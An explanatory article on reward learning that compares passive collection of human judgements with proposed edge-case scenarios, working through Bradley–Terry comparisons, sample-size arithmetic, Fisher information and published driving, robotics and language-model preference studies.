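# When proposed edge-case scenarios beat passive data collection for reward learning

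## Two ways to find situations for people to judge

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour by how much people would approve of it. Developers of robots, driving systems and language models use one when nobody can write the goal as a formula. They ask people to judge examples of behaviour, fit the function to those judgements, and then train the system towards behaviour that scores highly. Each judgement takes a person's time, and what the developer learns from it depends on the situation being judged. A developer can take situations from ordinary use and have people judge them as they come, which produces passive data. Alternatively, a system can choose or construct situations because people's judgements of them should be informative about the reward. These are called proposed scenarios.

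Many proposed scenarios are edge cases, situations where the current reward leads to the wrong behaviour. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, describe how engineers of self-driving cars usually find them. A designer looks at some representative traffic, writes a reward that works there, tests the car, finds a scene where the reward causes bad driving, revises it and repeats the process. Some of those scenes turn up only after the car is in service. Proposing scenarios is an attempt to find edge cases earlier.

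### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A reward model scores a situation or an answer using reward features, which are measurable properties that the reward depends on. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), a study of driving preferences, used seven: position relative to the lane centre, position relative to the road edge, alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane, and a penalty for reversing. Engineers typically write such lists by hand. Katz, Maleki and colleagues point out in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) that a poor list produces a model that misrepresents what people want. In a language model, the features are numbers inside the network, and most have no obvious name. One common model with seven billion parameters has 4,096 of them.

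The simplest reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ lists the feature values of option $x$ and $w$ lists the weights. People rarely state weights. They can, however, say which of two options they prefer, and the Bradley–Terry formula connects that answer to the reward:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(w \cdot [\phi(A) - \phi(B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

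In this model, people choose equally often between two options with equal rewards, and they choose the better option 88% of the time when its reward is two units higher. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. When the reward is linear, this is logistic regression on feature differences, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey of the statistics, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

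The formula depends only on differences between the options, which limits what can be learned from comparisons. Adding the same amount to every reward changes no prediction. A feature with the same value in both options does not affect the answer, so the answer gives no information about that feature's weight. If the options always differ by the same amount in one feature as in another, the answers depend only on the sum of the two weights. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not remove these limits.

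### A car, a cyclist and a row of parked cars

Suppose a car's reward depends on two features, its clearance from cyclists and its clearance from parked cars, both in metres. In ordinary traffic the cyclist rides alongside the parked cars, so a car that pulls out gains room from both, and the two clearances rise and fall together. In about 1 situation in 1,000, the car must pass between the cyclist and the parked cars through a narrow gap, where gaining clearance from one means losing it from the other. The example and its rate are invented, and drivers care about more than these two clearances.

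The table shows the probability that a person prefers the path with more room for the cyclist, calculated with the Bradley–Terry formula for one comparison of each kind under three possible pairs of weights.

| Weight on cyclist clearance | Weight on parked-car clearance | Ordinary traffic: half a metre more from both | Narrow gap: half a metre more from the cyclist, half a metre less from the parked cars |
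|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Suppose the true weights are 3 and 1. Ordinary comparisons fit all three rows equally well, so a procedure fitted only to them may return any of the three. A car with the weights in the last row drives correctly in 999 situations, but in the narrow gap it passes too close to the cyclist to leave more room beside the parked cars. Regret is the true reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. Here it is one unit in the gap and zero everywhere else. Real clearances would be less perfectly correlated, so ordinary comparisons would provide a little information about the ratio of the weights. A developer could calculate how many of these comparisons are needed from the rate of narrow gaps.

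### Rewards that pass their tests and fail in use

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same ambiguity with the trolley problem, in which a driver may divert a train to a track where it will harm fewer people. One candidate reward is based on the number of people harmed, while the other forbids actively diverting the train towards anyone. If every training situation has either an empty track or fewer people on the current track, both rewards always lead to the same action. They lead to different actions only when both tracks have people on them and the current track has more.

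Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, produced the failure in simulation. In one of their tasks, a robot arm feeds a patient with a spoon. They fitted a reward model to 52,326 comparisons labelled with a known true reward, and it predicted 97.6% of unseen comparisons of the same kind. A robot trained on this model succeeded in only 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. Almost every recorded motion had approached the mouth from the front, and the model had picked up on the signed difference between spoon and mouth. This difference shrinks with the distance until the spoon reaches the mouth, then keeps falling as the spoon passes behind the head, so the model gave its highest scores to carrying the spoon too far. Because the labels were simulated, human error cannot explain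 the failure.

Training makes such errors worse than their frequency in the data suggests. Optimising a learned reward pushes a system towards whatever scores highest, and Liu and colleagues note that this can lead to outputs that were rare or absent when people gave their judgements. High accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore of limited reassurance, because those comparisons usually come from the same familiar situations as the training data.

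Current robot reward models have the same weakness, although they use far larger networks. In a successful demonstration of wiping a table, the arm sweeps and the stain disappears at the same time. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, observe that a randomly sampled test set would contain few cases that separate the two. They assembled real recordings in which a usual cue no longer indicates whether the task was done: motion without effect, a wrong object or destination, a result later undone, and a camera view that hides the outcome. None of the 27 models they tested handled all four.

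### Where the situations come from

Developers can exert more or less control over which situations people judge. With the least control, people judge recorded situations as they come. If the recorded use resembles later use, this passive data follows the deployment distribution, meaning the situations that arise in real use, at their real frequencies. Common situations then get most of the judgements. In the cyclist example, about one judgement in a thousand concerns a narrow gap, however much narrow gaps matter.

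Even when scenes are drawn at random from a prepared set, someone has chosen what the set contains. The 2018 driving study used 7,000 comparisons prepared from 40 environments and 19 reward functions, after discarding reward functions that, for instance, encouraged the car to crash. Every path in the set was the best one under some plausible reward, so a random sample of these comparisons is a poor sample of traffic. He and Dragan allow the prepared set to be a log of several million miles of driving, a list of parameters such as the positions of cars and obstacles, or a learned model of the world. The generator is whatever supplies the scenarios, such as a simulator, a learned model, a parameter list or a language model.

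Selecting from a pool of records keeps real situations but changes how often they appear. It needs a selection rule, a score that determines which situation people see next. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, fit several reward models to the same answers and look for pairs of recorded motions on which the models disagree. If a fraction $p$ of the models ranks one motion higher, the score is $p(1-p)$, which peaks when the models split evenly. The robot has already performed these motions, so the method needs no simulator and no new, possibly unsafe trials.

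Waymo, the self-driving company, has selected from a much larger pool for a different purpose, to build a public dataset of difficult driving. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, combined hand-written rules with a language model that reads images. In a case study on 6,391,012 miles of logs, their automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers then cut this to 0.03%. The categories include groups of cyclists, cyclists losing control, and overtaking on narrow single-lane roads. For the scenes they label, trained raters choose three candidate paths for the car and score each from 0 to 10. The search selects rare and difficult scenes, but these may not help resolve doubt about a reward, because a scene can be hard to drive even when it is clear what people want. Selecting from a pool also cannot find a situation that nobody recorded.

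Construction removes that limit. Reddy and colleagues train a model of how an environment behaves and then search for imagined trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions, that maximise

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

Here $J(\tau)$ scores how useful a judgement of trajectory $\tau$ should be, $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's likelihood under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of realism relative to usefulness. The method uses four versions of $J$, which favour disagreement among reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and novelty. Searching for high predicted reward can reveal trajectories that the reward model wrongly rates highly. A simpler approach is to create a counterfactual example, a copy of a situation with one feature changed and the rest kept as fixed as possible. For example, one could take an ordinary street scene and move only the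 parked cars.

The line between selecting and constructing situations is blurred. He and Dragan sample candidate environments uniformly from a space of car and obstacle positions, then pick the one with the highest expected information gain, the amount by which the designer's response is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward weights. The environments are generated rather than recorded, but the last step is still selection from a list. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes an older division for machine learning in general, which separates constructing new queries from filtering a stream of examples and ranking a pool of them. The main difference between the last two is that a learner filtering a stream must keep or discard each example as it arrives, while one ranking a pool can compare the whole collection first.

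### What the proposed scenarios were compared with

Papers in this field report gains over "passive" or "random" baselines, but these terms have no settled meaning. Settles uses "passive learning" to mean random sampling from the same pool. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use "passive" for demonstrations, in which a person shows the robot what to do, and "active" for comparisons that the robot chooses. Their distinction concerns the kind of human input as well as the choice of situation.

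| Work | What the system proposes | What stands on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Settles | Examples from an unlabelled pool | Random examples from the same pool |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Comparisons between robot motions | Human demonstrations |
| Reddy and colleagues | Constructed trajectories | Trajectories that maximise the current learned reward; random actions; random draws from the generator |
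| He and Dragan | Environments with high expected information gain | Random environments from the same set; environments that a distance formula ranks as most difficult |

Of these alternatives, only a random draw from a pool that fairly records ordinary use amounts to passive data. Suppose a generator puts a narrow gap in half of its scenes, 500 times as often as narrow gaps appear in passive data. An experiment that compares a selection rule with random draws from this generator may report a small saving, because the random draws already include many narrow gaps. That result helps someone who already owns the generator decide whether to add a selection rule. It doesn't measure the generator's advantage over passive data, which someone dividing a budget between road records and simulated scenes needs to know.

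### What has to be weighed

The most often reported measure is judgements saved, which is how many fewer answers proposed scenarios need to reach the same accuracy or regret as a named baseline. This measure counts all answers equally, although a person may take longer to judge an artificial scene or may judge it less reliably. Measuring the time people take and how reliably they answer corrects for this. Settles recounts an early case in which people had to label constructed images of handwriting, many of which contained no recognisable character.

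Gains made on generated situations also have to carry over to real use. He and Dragan say their method works best when the prepared set covers everything the robot will meet, and that it may fail in unanticipated ways if deployment is drastically different. For example, weights learned from simulated gaps are of little use if the simulation leaves out the way real cyclists wobble.

Finally, unvaried features matter to people, but the generator never changes them. Each environment in the 2018 driving study contained only the user's car and one other car. None of the 7,000 comparisons included a cyclist, so no selection rule could have found a comparison that showed how much room a cyclist should get.

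## Estimating what passive data will leave unseen

Developers can estimate much of what passive data will miss before they pay anyone to judge the data. They need to know how often the important situations occur and how the options in those situations differ, and they can usually estimate both from unjudged records.

### How many judgements a rare situation takes

If a situation makes up a fraction $p$ of ordinary use, each judgement has a chance $p$ of covering it, so collecting $k$ instances takes $k/p$ judgements on average. For example, if narrow gaps make up 1 in 1,000 situations, collecting ten of them takes about 10,000 judgements.

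Planning around the average number of instances is risky, because an unlucky sample may contain far fewer. The chance that $n$ judgements include no instance at all is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. This falls to 5% at about $n = 3/p$. For a narrow gap with $p = 0.001$, a 95% chance of seeing at least one instance therefore takes about 3,000 judgements, and a 95% chance of seeing at least ten takes about 15,700. After 1,000 judgements, there is still a 37% chance of having seen none.

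The formula also works in reverse. If 3,000 randomly chosen records contain no example of a situation, its frequency is probably below 1 in 1,000. The situation may still cause serious harm when it happens.

Published figures show how large these numbers become for language models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) estimated how often conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for messages that show signs of suicidal thoughts, and of psychosis or mania. The last two columns below apply the arithmetic to those rates.

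| Situation | Frequency | Judgements for a 95% chance of one instance | Average judgements for 100 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap (invented rate) | 0.1% | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| Claude conversation with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 3,900 | 132,000 |
| ChatGPT message with signs of suicidal thoughts | 0.05% | 6,000 | 200,000 |
| ChatGPT message with signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 30,000 | 1,000,000 |

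Mistakes are rarer than the situations in which they occur. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) imagine a firm that screens web pages for hate speech on behalf of advertisers. They put hate speech at less than 0.1% of pages and suppose that the firm's classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. (The paper prints 95% as the error rate, but its result requires 5%.) The serious mistake, passing a hateful page as harmless, happens on 5% of 0.1% of pages, or 1 in 20,000. Someone checking random pages would therefore inspect about 20,000 to find one, including about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged. A 95% chance of finding one missed page takes 60,000 inspections, and more judgements if each page needs several people to label it reliably. Figures like these led Attenberg and colleagues to pay people to hunt for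 pages that would fool a classifier.

The right $p$ for learning the reward weights is the frequency of the situation, because every narrow gap helps to fit them, whether or not the current reward handles it correctly. To find examples of failure, $p$ should be that frequency multiplied by the failure rate.

Software can reduce the number of records people must read. Suppose a classifier detects 99% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages with 100 real cases, it would flag 99 of those cases and about 10,000 other messages, so people would read roughly 100 messages per real case found instead of 10,000. OpenAI makes the same point about false alarms, comparing its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It takes less work to sample from the part of ordinary use where the problem is concentrated. Sharma and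 colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some form of what they call disempowerment in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Finding 100 instances would take about 1,250 conversations of the first kind or over 10,000 of the second.

Both steps already select situations, and whatever a screen misses will also be missing from the data. The screen that Sharma and colleagues used kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations in a validation set. If the conversations it dropped differ from the rest, people will not see how.

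### Features that move together

A situation can be common and still teach nothing about the weights in dispute. Statisticians measure this with the Fisher information matrix, which Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply to choosing comparisons for language-model rewards. For a linear reward and answers that follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i q_i(1-q_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

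Here $d_i$ lists the feature differences between the two options in comparison $i$, and $q_i$ is the probability that people prefer the first option. With many comparisons, the inverse of this matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the fitted weights, so more information means smaller errors.

A comparison contributes little if the options hardly differ, because $d_i$ is then close to zero. It also contributes little if the answer is obvious, because $q_i(1-q_i)$ is largest when $q_i$ is one half and falls to 0 as $q_i$ approaches 0 or 1. Shen and colleagues give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player's strength.

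In the cyclist example, it is convenient to measure clearance in half-metres. Ordinary comparisons then have $d = (1, 1)$ and narrow gaps have $d = (1, -1)$, which gives

$$dd^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ in ordinary traffic}, \qquad dd^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \text{ in a narrow gap.}$$

Adding copies of the first matrix gives a multiple of it, which also has no inverse, so even ten million ordinary comparisons cannot determine the difference between the two weights. Adding one comparison involving a narrow gap makes the total invertible. However, a single answer is weak evidence, because 27% of answers would favour the parked cars under the true weights.

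The true weights of 3 and 1 per metre are 1.5 and 0.5 per half-metre, so their sum is 2 and their difference is 1. Each ordinary comparison adds 0.105 units of information about the sum, and each narrow gap adds 0.197 about the difference. A sample of 10,000 passive comparisons contains about 10 narrow gaps, though anything from 4 to 17 would be unsurprising. With 10, the standard error is 0.03 for the sum and 0.71 for the difference, so the developer knows the sum to within a few per cent but barely knows which clearance matters more. There is about a 10% chance that the ten answers split evenly or mostly favour the parked cars.

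A system that proposes narrow gaps can collect the same ten answers in ten judgements, up to 1,000 times fewer (a factor of $1/p$) if people judge both kinds of scene equally well. This reduction applies to estimating the difference between the weights, since narrow gaps contain no information about the sum. To bring both standard errors down to 0.1, a developer starting from nothing would need about 950 ordinary comparisons and 510 narrow gaps, or 1,460 judgements in total. Passive collection would take about 510,000 judgements to supply the narrow gaps, so the overall reduction is closer to a factor of 350.

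Someone who constructs scenes can also adjust the size of the trade-off. If the road leaves room to trade one metre of clearance instead of half a metre, each answer carries about 0.42 units of information about the difference, up from 0.197. Trading two metres yields only 0.28, because almost everyone would then give the same answer.

All these figures depend on $q$, which depends on weights that nobody knows yet. *Optimal $2^K$ Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) describes a common workaround, which is to assume that people are indifferent between the options. Every $q$ is then one half, and the matrix reduces to a quarter of the sum of $dd^{\top}$, which a developer can compute before anyone judges the pairs. The eigenvectors of the matrix with eigenvalues near zero are the combinations of weights that judgements of those pairs would leave undetermined. Each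 comparison can remove at most one such combination, so a language-model reward with 4,096 features needs at least 4,096 comparisons before the answers alone can fix every weight. With fewer comparisons, the training method's defaults determine the remaining combinations.

Real features are rarely as strongly correlated as the two clearances. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, report correlated features in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and derive how often a random pair separates two features, meaning that the features favour different options. If the differences in feature values between the options follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, the share of pairs that separate the features is $\tfrac{1}{2} - \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The last column below adds the standard result that, when answers are close to evenly split,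 estimating one of the weights to a given precision takes $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as many comparisons as it would if the features were uncorrelated.

| Correlation between the two features | Share of pairs that separate them | Comparisons needed, relative to no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 5 |
| 0.99 | 4.5% | 50 |

So even at a correlation of 0.99, there is far less to gain than in the cyclist example. Under this formula, the correlation would have to be about 0.999995 for only 1 in 1,000 pairs to be separating pairs. A thousandfold gain is plausible when two features differ only in one rare kind of situation, but much less plausible when they are merely similar.

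The calculation covers only the features on the developer's list. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) builds a list from the data for language models, where most features have no name. The method converts both answers in each pair to numerical summaries of their meaning, subtracts one from the other, and trains a small network called a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each difference from a few of 32 learned features. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis". These steps don't require human judgements of the answers. If the two answers in a pair never differ in whether they reflect secular or traditional values, the list will have no feature for that contrast, so someone has to notice that it is missing.

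Their comparison of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, illustrates how the way developers generated the answers largely determined what they could learn from people's choices. In both, people received the same instructions to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all. Community Alignment's answers came from one model, which was asked for four answers with diverse values, and they differed more in substance.

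Asking people for reasons may also help separate correlated features. If a driver prefers the wider path "because the cyclist had more room", that reason distinguishes the two weights in ordinary traffic, even without a narrow gap. Hwang et al. (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained robot reward models on preferences with reasons attached. They report up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy when test situations differed from the training data. People take longer to give reasons than choices, so a fair comparison with proposed scenarios would have to count that time.

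### When the same aim shapes the question and the answer

On the website LMArena, users send a prompt to two models and vote for the better answer. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, after controlling for length. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly refused a toxic request and the other had often complied. The people judging these refusals had asked for the harmful content themselves, so their votes are poor evidence of what other people would think of the same answers. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest, a reward model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

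Statisticians call this confounding. A common cause makes two things occur together, and an observer may mistake their association for a direct effect. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse it for preference data in general. A user's aim influences both what they ask and which answer they prefer. If people who want cautious answers mostly ask about medicine, and people who want bold ones mostly ask for fiction, the recorded preferences do not show how someone who wants caution would like a story told. A reward model may learn to favour caution because the topic is medical, when in fact the users' aims led them to prefer cautious answers.

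They tested the effect on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset with separate parts for helpfulness and harmlessness. They varied how often the type of prompt matched the aim behind the judgement. At a match rate of 0.5 the two were unrelated, and at 1.0 each aim appeared only with its own type of prompt. The table gives accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a request for help judged for harmlessness.

| Reward model | Accuracy on mismatched cases, match of 0.5 | Accuracy on mismatched cases, match of 1.0 |
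|---|---|---|
| Base | 60.0% | 54.9% |
| Multihead | 62.9% | 53.8% |
| Adversarial | 63.7% | 53.5% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the base model lost about half of its advantage over chance and the adversarial model lost about three quarters. The two more elaborate designs did better than the base model when the training data included mismatched cases, but they could not make up for the absence of such cases. Without any, they did slightly worse than the base model, though gaps of about one point may be noise. Accuracy was low throughout, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in a commercial reward model.

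A developer can look for this problem in advance by counting how often each aim occurs with each type of prompt. A combination with no examples will probably still have none however long passive collection continues. If the records do not include people's aims, the gap will not show up in the information matrix, because the matrix has no column for a cause that nobody recorded. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue for targeted interventions instead of purely passive data collection. One intervention is to assign prompts to judges at random, so that people also judge answers to questions they would not have asked.

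The topic of a conversation can mislead a reward model in a similar way. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the judges described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to most of those prompts. A reward model trained on the data could learn to penalise it everywhere, including in answers to people who had asked about it. Correcting this would require comparisons on prompts where sustainability matters, which a developer could propose directly.

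*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that some answers are more likely than others to prompt a click, a copy or a skip, so a lack of reaction does not mean disapproval. Explicit approval can also mislead. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual in conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. They suggest a conflict between what users like at the time and what serves them later, but add that some people may want to defer to the assistant. More ratings would measure immediate approval more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

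### Where passive data is enough

Passive data is usually sufficient for common situations. If a situation makes up 10% of ordinary use, collecting 100 instances takes about 1,000 judgements, and a system that proposed only that situation could reduce this by at most a factor of ten. The other 900 passive judgements are rarely wasted, since they help to fit the rest of the reward. The work of building a generator, and any extra time people need to judge its scenes, would reduce the saving further.

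Passive data is also sufficient for features that already vary separately. When two features have a correlation of 0.5, passive comparisons need only a third more judgements than if the features were uncorrelated, so a selection rule can save few judgements. The correlation check should cover the situations in which the reward will be used, because two features can be nearly uncorrelated overall and still move together on motorways or in medical questions.

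A random sample of ordinary use is the natural way to estimate how often something happens. The relative standard error of a count $k$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, so 400 instances are enough to estimate a frequency to within about 10% with 95% confidence. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found that 0.018% contained signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's guidance, with a 95% interval of 0.016% to 0.021%. Using language models to classify the conversations made so large a sample practical. The interval covers sampling error but not classifier mistakes. In validation, over 95% of the classifier's severity ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That standard is loose for counting severe cases, because it accepts a "severe" rating for a "moderate" conversation.

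Developers cannot get such frequencies from proposed scenarios, because whoever builds the set decides how often each situation appears. OpenAI tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Average regret also depends on the mix of scenes. If half the proposed scenes are narrow gaps, the reward that favours parked cars has an average regret of 0.5 per scene, but in traffic its average regret is 0.001. A developer needs the passive records to convert one figure into the other.

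## What proposed environments gained in driving and navigation experiments

The savings estimated for the narrow gap assume that the developer already knows which situation to ask about. Usually a system has to find the informative situations itself, and researchers have tested several ways of doing this in simulated driving and navigation. The proposals helped in most of these tests, either because the system could show people situations that the baseline never reached, because it picked more useful situations than a random draw from the same set would have, or both.

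### A designer's reward as evidence

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a hypothetical designer, Alice, who is writing a reward for an assistant that buys flights. She would pay 5 dollars to avoid a stopover and 3 dollars to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward's weights until the assistant picks the flight she wants from a training list. None of her attempts happens to make it pick an overnight flight by mistake, so she forgets to penalise overnight flights, and the assistant later buys one from a new list.

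Taken literally, Alice's reward puts no cost on overnight travel. Mindermann and colleagues treat it only as evidence that the resulting behaviour was good in the environment she was looking at. He and Dragan apply the same idea to driving. Suppose a designer has tested a reward with weights $\tilde{w}$ in environments $M_1, \dots, M_n$, while the true weights are $w^*$. The probability that she settles on $\tilde{w}$ is then

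$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto \exp\Big(\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde{w}, M_i})\Big)$$

Here $\xi_{\tilde{w}, M_i}$ is the path the car takes in environment $M_i$ when it maximises the designer's reward, $R_{w^*}$ is the true reward of that path, and $\beta$ sets how reliably designers find rewards that work. Bayes' rule converts this into a belief, meaning a probability for each possible set of true weights.

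In the cyclist example, a designer might write weights of 1 and 3 and test them in ordinary traffic. All three pairs of weights in the earlier table produce the same driving there, so her choice is equally probable whichever pair is true. The system therefore still considers the three pairs equally likely, and it still has a reason to show her a narrow gap.

### Choosing the next environment

He and Dragan's selection rule is expected information gain, which they calculate for each candidate environment $M$:

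$$f(M) = H[w] - \mathbb{E}\big[H[w \mid \text{designer's answer in } M]\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Mindermann and colleagues use an equivalent form, the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew the true weights. This form explains why the rule avoids questions that are a toss-up for the person. The answers to those questions are hard to predict but reveal little about the weights.

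In the cyclist example, if the three pairs of weights are equally likely, the total uncertainty is 1.58 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

| Comparison | Probability of preferring more room for the cyclist, under weights 3 and 1, 2 and 2, 1 and 3 | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, half a metre more from both | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0 bits |
| Narrow gap, trading half a metre | 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 | 0.11 bits |
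| Narrow gap, trading one metre | 0.88, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.32 bits |

He and Dragan's procedure repeats four steps:

1. The designer writes a reward that works in the environments shown so far. In an easier version, she writes a separate reward for the newest environment alone.
2. The software updates its belief about the true weights, which it represents by 500 sampled sets of weights.
3. It draws 64 candidate environments at random from a set of about 274,000 and plans the car's path in each one under each set of weights. These 32,000 plans take about four minutes on a cloud machine.
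4. It proposes the candidate with the highest expected information gain, and the designer revises the reward.

To keep this affordable, the software looks only one proposal ahead and assumes that the designer's next answer will equal the true weights exactly.

The random draw in step 3 limits how rare a situation the method can find. If narrow gaps made up 1 in 1,000 of the prepared environments, a list of 64 candidates would include at least one only 6% of the time, and nine rounds of proposals would include at least one 44% of the time. He and Dragan suggest searching over the positions of cars and obstacles directly, which would ease this limit.

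A proposed scene may also make a designer realise that the reward lacks a feature. When she adds one, He and Dragan's software measures it in the behaviour that all her earlier rewards produced, then infers the weights again, including the new one. Her earlier designs therefore count as evidence about the new weight too. Someone still has to notice that the feature is missing. The driving experiments used the same six features throughout. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, tried adding features in a small grid world, where a robot met environments in batches and later batches contained new features. The method adapted quickly to the new features, but it chose only which rewards to compare in each batch, not the environments.

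### Results with simulated designers and with experts

In He and Dragan's driving task, a car must merge into the leftmost of three lanes while avoiding two other cars and two traffic cones. The environments differ only in where the cars and cones start. The researchers compared information gain with random draws and with the most "difficult" environments. They ranked difficulty by summing the inverse distances to each car and cone, so crowded scenes came first.

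Simulated designers wrote rewards over nine rounds, and the researchers measured regret in 500 new environments, repeating the test from six random starting environments. Information gain led to lower regret than both alternatives, whether the designer wrote one reward for all environments or a separate reward for each (p < 0.05). The paper shows the size of the advantage in graphs but does not state how many rounds information gain saved. The simulated designers made the kind of mistakes that the method's formula assumes, which favours the method. Real designers may err in other ways, for instance by overlooking a cone.

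Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then took the designers' place over video calls. They had ten minutes to learn the features before designing rewards in four consecutive rounds. With three ways of picking environments and three random seeds, the four rounds made 36 reward designs, though the paper doesn't make clear whether each expert completed all 36 or the group shared them. The experts' true rewards were unknown, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules: driving too fast, driving too slowly, harsh control, hitting a car, hitting an obstacle, leaving the road and entering the wrong lane. Rewards designed with the help of information gain caused the fewest violations on average in new environments.

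A violation count only roughly approximates regret. Tailgating breaks none of the seven rules, and He and Dragan point out that slamming on the brakes can be right when there is an accident ahead. The study still provides evidence missing from the simulations, because the experts made the mistakes themselves.

### Why informative scenes can look easy

Many of the most useful environments scored low on difficulty. In one, there were only two other cars on the road, yet the current reward made the car crash. The crowded scenes were often repetitive and caused no failures, probably because earlier revisions of the reward had already dealt with crowding.

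The information-gain formula explains the difference. A scene is informative when rewards that are still plausible lead to different driving, so traffic that blocks the road and makes the car brake under all of them reveals nothing about which reward is right. A distance formula that counts only cars and cones rates a narrow gap with one cyclist and no other traffic as easy, but that scene distinguishes the three pairs of weights.

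He and Dragan also argue against searching directly for rule violations, a practice they describe as common in industry. Some of the scenes that experts rated as the clearest failures broke none of the seven rules, and in several of these the car narrowly avoided a collision. A search for crashes would miss these scenes, but the designer can use them to see where the reward separates acceptable from unacceptable driving.

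### ReQueST and the hidden trap

Reddy and colleagues call their method of constructing trajectories ReQueST. They train a model of the environment on random actions, then search for one imagined trajectory under each of the four selection rules. A user labels every step as good, unsafe or neutral, four neural networks learn to predict the labels, and the cycle repeats. An agent acts on the learned reward only afterwards.

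One test was a navigation task on a square map with a goal region in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. The four rules led to questions about different parts of the map.

| Selection rule | Where its questions fell | What the answers settled |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among the four networks | Edges of the goal and the trap | The exact shape of each region |
| High predicted reward | At first the upper right corner, later the goal | Whether places with high scores deserved them |
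| Low predicted reward | Inside the trap | Where the unsafe region was |
| Novelty | Corners of the map | That neither region extended that far |

The second rule corrected an extrapolation error. The starting demonstrations contained neutral steps in the lower left and good steps further up and to the right, inside the goal, so the networks gave high scores to everything beyond the goal in the same direction. ReQueST's first questions about high predicted reward came from that area. The user labelled it neutral, and the false scores disappeared before any agent acted on them.

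How much each rule helped depended on the task. In navigation, only dropping the disagreement rule made results worse. In a car-racing game, dropping the search for low predicted reward hurt results most, since driving off the road was otherwise rare in the data. In a digit-recognition test, the novelty rule helped early on but later wasted questions on digits that looked alike.

During training, the navigation agent started in the lower left corner, close to the goal. In the test, it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap. Two baselines collected labels by acting in the training environment, one following the current reward and the other moving at random. Their agents never reached the goal in the test and ended up in the trap 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap.

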